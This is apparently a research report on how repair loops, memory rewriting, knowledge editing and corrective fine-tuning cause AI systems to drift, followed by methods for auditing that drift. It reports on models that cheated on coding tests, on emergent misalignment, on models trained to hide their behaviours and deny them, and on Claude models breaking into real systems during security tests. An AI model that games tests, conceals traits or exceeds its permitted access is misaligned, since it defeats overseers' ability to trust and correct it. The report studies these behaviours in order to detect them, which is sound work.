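Most of the unsafe behavior was present in the first round. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe answers to 84% of questions in the first round and 81% in the third, so storing its own answers did not make it worse. With biased feedback, the rate rose from 85% to 89%. In tasks that used tools, the rate reached 84% by the third round without biased feedback and 94% with it. Both versions faced the same tasks, so the feedback probably caused most of the third-round differences of 8 and 10 points. This amplification is mild, although rates that start above 80% have little room to rise.

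Combining safety instructions with a tool for correcting memories lowered Qwen3-235B's third-round rate from 77% to 17% on questions, but only from 83% to 70% in tasks with tools.

### Notes that get worse as agents rewrite them

An agent that keeps adding notes will eventually have too many, so some systems ask a model to rewrite the whole collection after every task. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a failure of this method that they call context collapse. In a system called Dynamic Cheatsheet, the notes contained 18,282 tokens after 60 steps, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite shrank the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

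The proposed remedy, ACE, stores notes as separate items, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or did harm. A model proposes small additions, and ordinary software merges them into the collection, so no single step rewrites everything. On tasks involving everyday apps, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.5%, while Dynamic Cheatsheet reached 51.9%.

ACE still depends on good feedback. In a test of labeling financial documents, it raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when it could see the correct answers after each attempt. Without them, it lowered accuracy to 67.3%.

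Context collapse is easy to detect because the notes suddenly lose more than 99% of their length. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes slower damage that would be harder to notice. GPT-5.4 could solve a set of 19 visual puzzles without notes. It then went through the set repeatedly, and after each puzzle it updated its notes while it could see the correct solution. After ten rounds it solved only 53% of them. When it instead wrote its notes from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one.

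A larger version of the experiment, repeated ten times with 33 puzzles, gives a more reliable estimate. Average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten rounds. The model had merged lessons from unrelated puzzles and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied.

To find the cause, the researchers restricted what the model could do or see during an update:

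| How the model updated its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Added, deleted and rewrote lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, but never rewrote them | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the original records instead of lessons | 76.6% |

Banning rewriting raised accuracy by about 21 points, from 43.2% to 64.0%. Among the versions that only added lessons, hiding earlier lessons raised accuracy by 20 points. The damage from rewriting seems to accumulate, because each rewrite loses or distorts something. Flawed lessons may also amplify errors, since the improvement from hiding earlier lessons suggests that they made new ones worse.

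Stronger models that managed their own notes also declined from their peaks. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes, peaked at 80% with them and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still above its starting score. Some decline from a peak is likely by chance, because the peak is the best of several noisy scores. But seven published memory systems, including ACE, also declined from their peaks in at least one setting. Small itemized edits therefore prevent a sudden collapse, but not always a gradual decline.

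### Evidence from long-running agents

The most detailed figures on drift over months of operation come from a simulation. *Agent Drift* models 847 workflows, and in the median case detectable drift begins after 73 interactions. In workflows that drift, 50.6% of tasks succeed, compared with 87.3% in stable ones. These figures follow from the model's assumptions rather than from observations of working agents. The simulation also predicts that regularly summarizing an agent's history would cut drift by about half, but in the experiments by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, repeated summarizing made the agents' notes worse.

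There is much less evidence from agents in ordinary use. Some of it concerns OpenClaw, software for personal agents that stores an agent's personality, rules and memories in editable files. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports an experiment that kept agents from editing their own personality files because Shambaugh had documented personality drift earlier that year. The precaution suggests that this drift occurs in practice, but it doesn't show how common it is.

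OpenClaw agents can also pick up errors while nobody is using them. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (2026) studied a January 2026 version that regularly browsed sites in the background, in the same session it used to talk to its owner. In an isolated copy of the system, ordinary misinformation from social posts entered the agent's memory and influenced its later behavior, even though the posts contained no hidden instructions from an attacker.

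Restoring an agent's original instructions may not undo such changes if its memories remain. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small pilot that edited an agent's instructions, let it accumulate memories, then restored the instructions and measured how much of the change in its answers remained. The pilot didn't test restoring the instructions and clearing the memory together, so it can't show whether the agent had kept a learned behavior or was reacting to extra text in its context.

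## Retraining or editing a model to remove a fault

Developers repair a fault in the model itself by editing some of its parameters or training it on corrected examples, since clearing an agent's notes can't fix such a fault. Either repair may remove the fault, but it may also hide the fault from the usual tests or create a new one.

### Editing one fact at a time

Knowledge editing changes selected parameters so that a model gives a new answer to one factual question, such as who the president of the United States is. It costs far less than retraining. ROME, a popular method from 2022, changes a single layer of the network. That layer receives a vector k (a list of numbers) that represents the subject of the question, and multiplies it by a table of parameters W. ROME first finds the output v that would lead to the new answer. It then changes W so that the layer's output for any subject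 j shifts by

(v − Wk) × s(k, j) / s(k, k)

where s measures how similar two vectors are. For the edited subject the fraction is 1, so the output becomes exactly v. Other subjects usually receive a small share of the same shift, because their similarity to k is rarely zero. Over many edits, these small shifts can add up, especially if they mostly point the same way.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made up to 1,000 edits in a row to two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. With the editing method ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the models gradually lost earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, after between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit disabled the model, which lost almost all the earlier edits, failed the language tasks and could no longer be edited to add new facts.

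A single edit could even disable a previously unedited model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested three models with ROME edits from a dataset of about 22,000 false statements, applying each edit to a new copy. Only 85 edits disabled GPT-J, 77 disabled GPT-2-XL and 21 disabled Llama 2 7B. The standard check, which measures whether unrelated answers stayed the same, did not reliably detect the damage, since one disabled model got a perfect score and one healthy model got zero.

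Yang and colleagues took the 107 edits that had each caused at least one model to collapse and applied them one after another. Nearly every combination of editing method and model collapsed within 60 edits. By contrast, Llama 2 7B performed almost as well after 107 ordinary ROME edits as it had before them.

*Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced the sudden collapses to a mistake in ROME's published code, which mixed two versions of k, one averaged over several contexts and one taken from the question alone. The denominator in the formula is then computed from two different vectors, so it can come close to zero and make the shift enormous. After 5,000 edits with the original code, GPT-J gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in only 62.4% of cases, compared with 97.9% with the corrected code. The slow decline remained after the correction, so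 it came from the accumulation of edits that worked as designed.

### Longer sequences and less visible damage

*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) identified two likely reasons for the gradual decline. First, editing made the model too confident in each new fact. Llama 3 8B gave facts it already knew an average probability of 49%, but gave edited facts up to 99%. Second, the edited parameters kept growing in overall magnitude, to more than ten times the original with one method, so the edited layers increasingly outweighed the rest of the network. The paper's method stops each edit as soon as the new answer becomes the most likely one, and limits the growth in magnitude. It made 10,000 edits without lowering the model's performance on six general tasks.

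Later methods allow more edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that its edits still work after 20,000 have been made. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance for up to 2 million edits, but acknowledges that it did not evaluate the edited models at that scale. Most of the methods compared in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still performed poorly at 6,000 edits.

Some early success rates were also too high. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) showed that evaluators had fed models the correct words of the answer as they went along, so an early mistake could not lead to later ones. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, let models write their answers unaided. They applied a long sequence of edits to a small reasoning model:

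| Method | Correct on edited facts | Correct on unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 3% | 15.5% |
| ROME | 1% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit, which tries to protect other knowledge | 46% | 8% |
| Corrections stored as text and looked up when needed | 90% | 15.5% |

The last method answers more slowly, but it leaves the model's parameters alone, so it can't damage them.

Editing can also damage behavior that none of these tests cover. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, edited 1,000 facts in Qwen2.5-7B with a cautious form of low-rank training. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed at 62.75%. Anand also tested the model on unedited facts, giving it a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one with each question. Editing lowered accuracy on these questions from 59.2% to 47.1%.

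In a separate test of how well the model judged conflicting evidence, the edits did about twenty times as much harm as random parameter changes of the same size, so the repair itself caused this change. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, tripled, which could have served as a warning. Yang and colleagues had recommended it as a check after editing that takes little compute.

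Three of the five model and method combinations Anand tried fell to the level of guessing on MMLU, although every edit counted as a success. One of the three used AlphaEdit, which had preserved reasoning well in tests by Ren and colleagues. Anand estimated one of AlphaEdit's inputs from fewer samples than usual, which may have contributed to the drop, but the contrast suggests that a method's safety on one model is weak evidence of its safety on another.

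### Negative flips

Developers can also replace the whole model with a better one. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term negative flip for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that flip this way. In an invented test of 1,000 customer questions, an update raises accuracy from 80% to 85%:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
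|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The update fixes 90 answers and breaks 40, for a negative flip rate of 4%. The two accuracy figures don't determine the number of negative flips, which could be anywhere from 0 to 150 for the same improvement. A customer who relied on one of the 40 broken answers notices only the loss. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also measures the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips, which here is 40 out of 150, or 27%.

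More training data doesn't prevent these miscorrections. According to *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), fine-tuning afresh on old and new data together raises accuracy but produces many negative flips. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that a new architecture can also cause them, because it may make different mistakes even if it makes fewer overall.

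*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes several remedies. Developers can train the new model partly to imitate the old one, combine several models, or keep the old model alongside the new one and choose between their answers case by case. Comparing two versions can't show whether flips accumulate, since the next update might restore the 40 lost answers or lose 40 more.

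### Narrow training data with broad effects

Corrective fine-tuning depends on good examples, and bad ones can harm a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) analyze an effect they call emergent misalignment, which they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained insecure code. The model then gave harmful or extreme answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

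The effect is a form of amplification, because a fault in one kind of task spread to many others. But the corruption was narrow in subject rather than small, since every training example was bad. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI mixed good and bad examples in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Broad misalignment appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it took 75%. They attribute the spread to the bad examples strengthening patterns that the model had already learned from text about unpleasant or sarcastic characters.

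Stopping training earlier may help. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), seven training runs on insecure code led to emergent misalignment. In five of them, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before any misalignment appeared.

### Removing the fault or hiding it

Wang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so good examples from another field had suppressed the broad misbehavior without fully removing the original fault.

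Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether such repairs still hold when a question resembles the bad training data. They asked GPT-4o models the usual questions, then repeated them with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python code:

| Training | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with good chat examples | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
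| 90% insecure code mixed with good chat examples | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 good chat examples | Near 0% | 0.41% |

Mixing in good data mostly hid the misalignment, while training on good data afterward removed nearly all of it. The 0.41% is about 10 answers out of 2,400, though the original model gave no misaligned ones. The 20% mix had four good examples for every bad one, and the model trained on good data afterward had fewer than two, so a shortage of good data doesn't explain the difference. A model trained on both kinds together may learn to behave badly only when a task looks like code. The owl lineages similarly kept a trait tied to the system prompt used in their training.

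### Safety training that worked only in chat

Safety training left a much larger gap in an experiment at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which Dubiński and colleagues recount. The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The model learned to pass coding tests by cheating, then began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misbehavior to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misbehavior remained in agentic tests.

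The safety training hid the remaining misbehavior from anyone who tested the model only in chat, but did not create it. This does not contradict the OpenAI result. Wang and colleagues measured misalignment mainly with 44 written questions, so their repair might also have looked less complete in agentic tasks.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with inoculation prompting, which limits how far the fault spreads. They told the model in its training prompt that cheating was acceptable, so that it wouldn't learn to associate cheating with being malicious. This reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude.

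Inoculation may also hide some of the misbehavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under a prompt that described this as its job. When they reused the prompt with unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned if the model had trained on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% without written reasoning in the training data and 3.1% with it. Anthropic's model learned from its own attempts and wrote out its reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked better there. But Anthropic's tests also left out the training prompt, which is the cue most likely to bring back hidden misbehavior.

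In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute report a replication with open models that found less misalignment to repair. Their models often learned to cheat but did not consistently become broadly misaligned. One of the most misaligned models misbehaved in 65% of cases in a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but in no more than 5.5% in each of three other tests. Whether cheating spreads to general misbehavior therefore seems to depend on the model and the training.

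Developers can also try to suppress the internal pattern behind the misbehavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two attempts to penalize such patterns during training. Both failed, in one case because the model learned to represent the same trait another way. Completely blocking the pattern worked better, and the misalignment did not return during a second pass through the training data.

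Evidence from commercial models is less direct. In September 2026, Anthropic examined incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. Biased reasoning had become less common in successive models, and Anthropic suspects that updated training tasks were responsible, although it could not identify a single root cause. It has since added tests for these behaviors, including a faulty security exercise that the model can't solve without breaking the rules.

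## How to measure drift across repair cycles

A repair loop can pass its own checks in every cycle while the system's behavior drifts, so engineers need a separate way to measure the change. An audit could have five steps:

1. Freeze the original version, store it where the loop can't change it, and compare every later version with it.
2. Make a control run on a copy with no planted fault.
3. Plant a small, known corruption in a second copy and calculate the amplification factor.
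4. Test behavior that the validator doesn't check.
5. Save and measure every version, not only the best so far.

Researchers have tried each step somewhere, but the combination is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it on a repair loop.

| Step | Where researchers have tried it | What remains untried |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen original | Simulated updates to medical software, document editing | Dozens of real repairs to one program |
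| Control run | Lineages of models from untreated teachers | Patching agents |
| Planted corruption | Disk faults in storage systems, wrong examples in self-distillation, owl lineages | Following a planted fault through many code repairs |
| Unchecked behavior | Differential tests of patches, withheld tests, reversible edits | Repeating these tests after every repair |
| Every version | Repairs to infrastructure code | Using the record to trigger an alarm |

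### Why the comparison needs a fixed starting point

If a validator accepts any repair that lowers accuracy by no more than 0.5 percentage points from the previous version, fifty repairs could each pass and together lower accuracy by 25 points.

Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. An update had to improve either the share of sick patients the software detects or the share of healthy patients it clears, and could lose up to 5 points on the other measure. In one simulation, each update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the next update did the reverse. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version let both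 measures fall well below their starting values. Policies that compared each update with all earlier approved versions limited the decline.

Comparing updates only with the original also has a weakness. When the simulated updates first improved and later got worse, this policy did about as badly as approving everything, because an update could lose all the earlier gains and still be close to the original. Engineers should therefore also keep later versions that people have approved for comparison. The stricter policies are also slower to accept real improvements. When every update was much better than the last, one of them ended about 4 points behind the policy that compared updates only with the last version.

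### Control runs and planted faults

The control copy and the copy with the planted fault need the same workload. Both should run in isolation so that the fault doesn't reach customers or enter a record that other repairs use. Engineers can plant faults in the code, the tests or the stored notes, and the results may depend on which they choose.

The tests themselves can also produce differences. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same language model twice on about 25,000 questions. Overall accuracy hardly moved, but tiny rounding errors changed 1.3% of the individual scores. Switching hardware or serving software changed up to 2.8% of them. Engineers should therefore also test the frozen version twice to see how much the measurement varies, and use the control run to see what the loop changes.

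### Testing what the validator doesn't check

A differential test runs two versions on the same input and compares the outputs. Engineers don't need to know the correct output, so they can use any real input, but the test can't show which version is right. In the invented shop, the original code refunds $20.02 for the $20.01 bundle and the repaired code refunds $20.00. A differential test would reveal the change, but only a held-out test based on the written policy would show that both amounts are wrong.

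Held-out tests take work because someone has to determine each correct answer and keep it out of the repair loop. Reversible edits, such as splitting a ledger and merging it again, avoid some of this work because the original document is the correct answer.

Saving every version helps engineers find the repair that caused a change. If an order was right in version 0 and wrong in version 50, they can test version 25, then keep testing the middle of whichever half contains the change. Six tests are enough if the behavior changed only once.

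### How many test cases an audit needs

If no failures occur in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. An audit that examines 30 repairs and finds no damage therefore can't rule out a loop that does damage in one repair out of ten. To bring the limit down to 1%, engineers would need to examine about 300 repairs and find no damage in any of them.

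Small declines also take many cases to detect. If accuracy falls from 99% to 98%, engineers need about 2,300 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. They need this many partly because one version may get easier cases when the two are tested on different ones.

A paired test removes this source of error by giving both versions the same cases. Only the cases where one version is right and the other is wrong matter. If f is the share of such cases and δ is the fall in accuracy, the formula that Kübler and colleagues use gives, for the same two error risks,

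n ≈ 7.85 × f/δ²

If a loop breaks 1.2% of cases and fixes 0.2%, then f, the share of cases that change, is 0.014 and δ, the net loss, is 0.01, so about 1,100 cases are enough to detect the loss. Detecting a loss of half a point with the same f would take about 4,400. Losses too small to detect in one cycle add up, which is another reason to compare with the frozen original. A total loss of 25 points would show in a few dozen cases.

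Using this kind of test with about 20,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues detected a fall of 0.3 points in a version of Llama 3.3 70B that stored some intermediate results less precisely. By their formula, a test of that size would detect such a fall only about 65% of the time.

They also suggest leaving out cases whose results never change when the original model answers them repeatedly with some randomness. This cut one benchmark almost in half and kept about 86% of the changes that a heavily compressed model produced. Leaving such cases out of a drift audit is risky, because a repair could break cases that used to be reliable.

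A test for lower accuracy also misses negative flips when the loop fixes as many cases as it breaks. In one compressed model, 8.7% of the scores changed while accuracy stayed the same. Kübler and colleagues see no accuracy concern in this result, which is reasonable if the aim is to make a model cheaper to run. The owner of a refund service would still want to know which customers now get a different amount.

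### A chart for slow change

A cumulative-sum chart adds up small losses that would look harmless one at a time. After each cycle, engineers take the new loss x, subtract an allowance k and add the result to a running total S, which can't go below zero:

S′ = max(0, S + x − k)

Engineers investigate when S exceeds a limit h. In lecture slides titled *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting k to half the shift that engineers want to detect, so that the chart detects that shift sooner than any other chart with the same rate of false alarms.

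A common choice is to set k to half the normal scatter of the measurements and h to five times the scatter. According to *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a blog post from the statistics software maker JMP, these settings give a false alarm about once in 465 samples. They detect a lasting shift as large as the scatter after about 10 samples, compared with 44 for a chart that judges each sample separately. These figures assume independent measurements and a sudden shift that then stays constant. Drift in a repair loop may be less regular, so the figures are only a guide.

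### A worked example

Suppose the shop audits its refund agent over ten repair cycles. It uses 2,000 past orders that the agent has never had access to, and an accountant works out the correct refund for each from the written policy. The original code gets 20 of them wrong. Engineers make two copies of the system and plant a fault in one, so that it ignores a certain discount code and gets 60 more orders wrong. The agent then works on both copies.

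| | Frozen original | Control run | Run with planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds at the start | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong refunds after ten cycles | 20 | 60 | 150 |

The amplification factor is (150 − 60)/60 = 1.5, so in this pair of runs the loop enlarged the planted fault by half. Errors also accumulated in the control run, where wrong refunds tripled without any planted fault.

Compared with the original, the control copy broke 46 orders and fixed 6. If the agent had been equally likely to break or fix an order, a split this uneven would occur far less than once in a million audits. But the validator compared each version only with the one before it and allowed a loss of up to 10 orders (0.5 points). No cycle lost more than 6 orders, so every repair passed.

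A cumulative-sum chart would have caught the problem halfway through. From earlier repairs that people reviewed, the engineers know that the net number of newly wrong refunds normally scatters around zero by about 2 per cycle. They set k to 1 and h to 10:

| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net new wrong refunds | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Running total S | 2 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 15 |

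The total passes the limit in cycle 5. An ordinary chart that flags only single values above 6 (three times the scatter) would have flagged nothing in all ten cycles.

The agent doesn't make the same repairs every time, so the engineers repeat the experiment to get five pairs of runs. The amplification factors are 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.1, with an average of 1.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 2.15, which includes 1, so the planted fault might only have persisted. In the five control runs, the number of wrong refunds rose by between 31 and 52. The shop can conclude that its agent accumulates errors, but not yet that it amplifies them. With the same scatter, twelve pairs would narrow the interval to about 1.2 to 1.8.

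### Finding an unknown change in a model

The shop can measure drift in its refunds because it knows what a correct refund is. But a language model can change in ways nobody thought to test, and then the auditor has to identify the change before measuring it.

Drift is hard to detect with only the current model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained them not to admit to the behavior. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of the investigations.

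The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many text openings, which the suspected model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered success by about 4 points on the models with the stronger training against confessing. The investigator often had useful evidence and failed to use it. In one case, a tool's output pointed to programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed that the model was cheating on coding tests.

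Engineers who audit a repair loop have an advantage over this investigator because they can keep the model from before the repairs. They can give both versions the same ordinary texts, record the activations at the same points and subtract one set from the other. If the difference has a similar direction across many unrelated texts, the repair has probably changed something general. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an experiment by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent used such comparisons to identify the subject of the fine-tuning, and did so significantly better than methods that only prompted the model. But fine-tuning on one narrow subject leaves unusually clear traces, and drift from many different repairs may be more diffuse and harder to interpret.

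*Distill to Detect*

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) use the earlier version of a model to make a hidden preference easier to notice. They trained small models to prefer owls or the soft drink Fanta, using number sequences that mentioned neither. They then chose versions that showed the preference when asked about favorites but almost never mentioned it otherwise.

The method attaches a small trainable component, a cartridge, to the original model. The cartridge acts like a short prompt made of numbers instead of words. It is trained until the original model with the cartridge gives nearly the same probabilities as the suspected model on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The cartridge is too small to copy every difference, so it mainly captures the strongest consistent one. It omits many of the finer changes that kept the preference out of unrelated answers, so the preference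 becomes more obvious.

An auditing agent called Petri then questioned the models in 30 separate sessions each, or read more simply, had 30 chances to name the preference:

| Model and preference | Suspected model | Original model with cartridge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, owls | 37% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Fanta | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B, owls | 12% | 40% |
| Qwen3 4B, Fanta | 8% | 47% |

Larger trainable components learned the preference too, but they also learned to hide it, and detection hardly improved. The method still worked after the researchers trained the owl model further on math problems, succeeding in 28 of 30 sessions.

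The test conditions were favorable. The researchers told Petri that the model had a planted preference, though not what it was. They had also created the preference with a prompt, which a cartridge can imitate especially well. Talaei and colleagues expect weaker results for faults that spread across many parts of a model's behavior. The method requires access to the original model and to the suspected model's output probabilities, which a company auditing its own repair loop would normally have.

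*Comparing several training updates*

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for a hidden trait in the parameters in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. They have one teacher produce training data for several unrelated tasks, such as listing minerals and summarizing news, and train a separate copy of the original model on each. The tasks require different skills, so each copy's parameters change differently. But if the teacher passes on a hidden trait, that part of the change should be much the same in every copy.

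The method therefore looks for a change that is consistent, even if it is small. In a simplified example with four tasks, it divides the average size of each part by its variance:

| Part of the change | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trait | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Task skill | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 16 | 0.31 |

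The skill is five times as large as the trait on average, but after the division the trait is about 320 times as large.

In tests on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks, removing the direction found this way from a model's training update eliminated the model's preference for an animal and left its performance on the task nearly unchanged. Pushing the parameters far along the same direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an auditor could discover the trait without knowing it in advance.

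The calculation always returns a direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening step. They tested it only on animal preferences in one model with low-rank training. The method also relies on the trait appearing consistently across tasks, so it might miss one that depends on context, as the owl preference did in the later generations of the lineage experiment.

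### Monitoring a fleet of agents

A company with many agents can't examine each one this closely. VIGIL, a monitoring system by Cruz, reads the agents' event logs instead. In its December 2025 version, fixed rules give each event a label and an intensity between 0 and 1. For example, a late reminder might be labeled "frustration" with an intensity of 0.9. The system adds up recent events, lists the agent's strengths and recurring failures, and proposes changes to its instructions and code. It can't alter a protected core of the instructions.

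The first test used a log of only 12 events from an artificial reminder agent. VIGIL found that the agent reported success before the reminder service had confirmed anything, and that confirmations took 97 seconds on average. When its own diagnostic tool crashed during the test, VIGIL described the error and suggested a fix, which a person then made.

A later version of VIGIL monitors whole fleets of agents. Cruz compared it with three other systems on 20 agents over seven episodes, and repeated the test with three random seeds. Only VIGIL detected new kinds of failure, in the fourth episode, and one of the other systems missed drift for five episodes. None of the four raised a false alarm. Detection results were the same for all three seeds, so the repetitions add little evidence beyond the first 140 agent episodes. Even if all 140 had been healthy, the true false alarm rate could still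 be about 2%.

The design of the earlier version also suggests that it would miss small, recurring errors. It halves the weight of an event every 12 hours, so less than 0.01% remains after a week, and it discards most events with a strength below 0.25. This suits sudden problems, but a small error that recurs for months would never build up. The system might not count an underpaid refund as a problem at all if the log records it as a success. Fleet monitoring of this kind therefore can't replace a comparison with a frozen original.

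### False alarms, intended changes and tests that become targets

An audit that tests many behaviors is likely to raise a false alarm. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64% even if nothing has drifted. Engineers can lower the risk for each test to 0.25%, which brings the total back to about 5%, but each test then needs nearly twice as many cases to detect the same drift as reliably.

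Auditing agents also raise false alarms. In about a quarter of the sessions that Talaei and colleagues ran, the auditor reported a bias in favor of nuclear energy that nobody had planted. If engineers accepted any bias reported at least once in ten sessions, they would have a 94% chance of accepting this one. Talaei and colleagues instead count the sessions in which the auditor reports the same bias. That helps, but a false finding can also recur, so engineers should run the auditor on the original model too.

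Some differences from the original are intentional. If the shop decides to start refunding shipping costs, the refund for every order with shipping will differ from the frozen version's. Engineers can record who approved the change and update the correct answers for those orders only. If they replaced the frozen original with the current version, all the drift up to that point would become part of the new standard.

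The audit can also lose its value if its results feed back into the loop, because the agent can then keep proposing repairs until one passes, as it does with the validator. If the audit detects 90% of harmful repairs, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 harmful proposals passes. This can happen even if the agent never sees the test cases and learns only whether each repair passed.

Feng and colleagues designed approval policies that reduce this problem by testing each update only on data collected after its developers proposed it. A repair audit could likewise replace its cases regularly. Scores on old and new cases aren't directly comparable, but engineers can run both the frozen original and the repaired system on the new cases and measure the difference between them.

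## How to design and supervise a repair loop

A repair loop relies on tools that engineers rarely check, such as the program that builds the repaired code. If one of these tools is corrupt, even a correct repair can produce a faulty system.

### A compiler that restores its own flaw

A compiler translates source code, which programmers write and read, into an executable, which the computer runs and people seldom read. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how a flaw can survive in the executable alone:

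1. He changed a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the login program of the Unix operating system, it added a secret password that opened any account.
2. He added a second change that recognized the compiler's own source code and inserted both changes whenever someone compiled it.
3. He compiled this version, installed it as the official compiler and could then delete both changes from the source code.

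The source code was now clean, but each compiler built from it still had the flaw. An engineer who found the secret password and rebuilt everything from clean source code would put the password back.

Thompson planted this flaw deliberately, but another example in his lecture shows how a similar flaw could arise by accident. Programmers write the vertical tab character as \v. To make a compiler recognize this symbol, Thompson first put the character's code number, 11, in the compiler's source code. After compiling that version, he could replace the 11 with \v, because the new compiler recognized it. From then on, the number existed only in the executable, which passed it on to every later version. If he had typed 12 by mistake, later versions would have kept using 12, and nobody could have found the error by reading the source code.

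### Checking one tool with another

*David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* explains a way to detect such flaws. For a compiler that normally compiles itself, the check has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect executable, bit by bit.

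The executable from step 1 will differ from the suspect one, because two compilers translate the same code into different instructions. But it should behave as the source code specifies, so in step 2 it should produce exactly what an uncorrupted version of the suspect compiler would. If the suspect executable contains Thompson's flaw, it won't match the output of step 2. The check would also expose the wrong tab number, as long as the second compiler has the right one.

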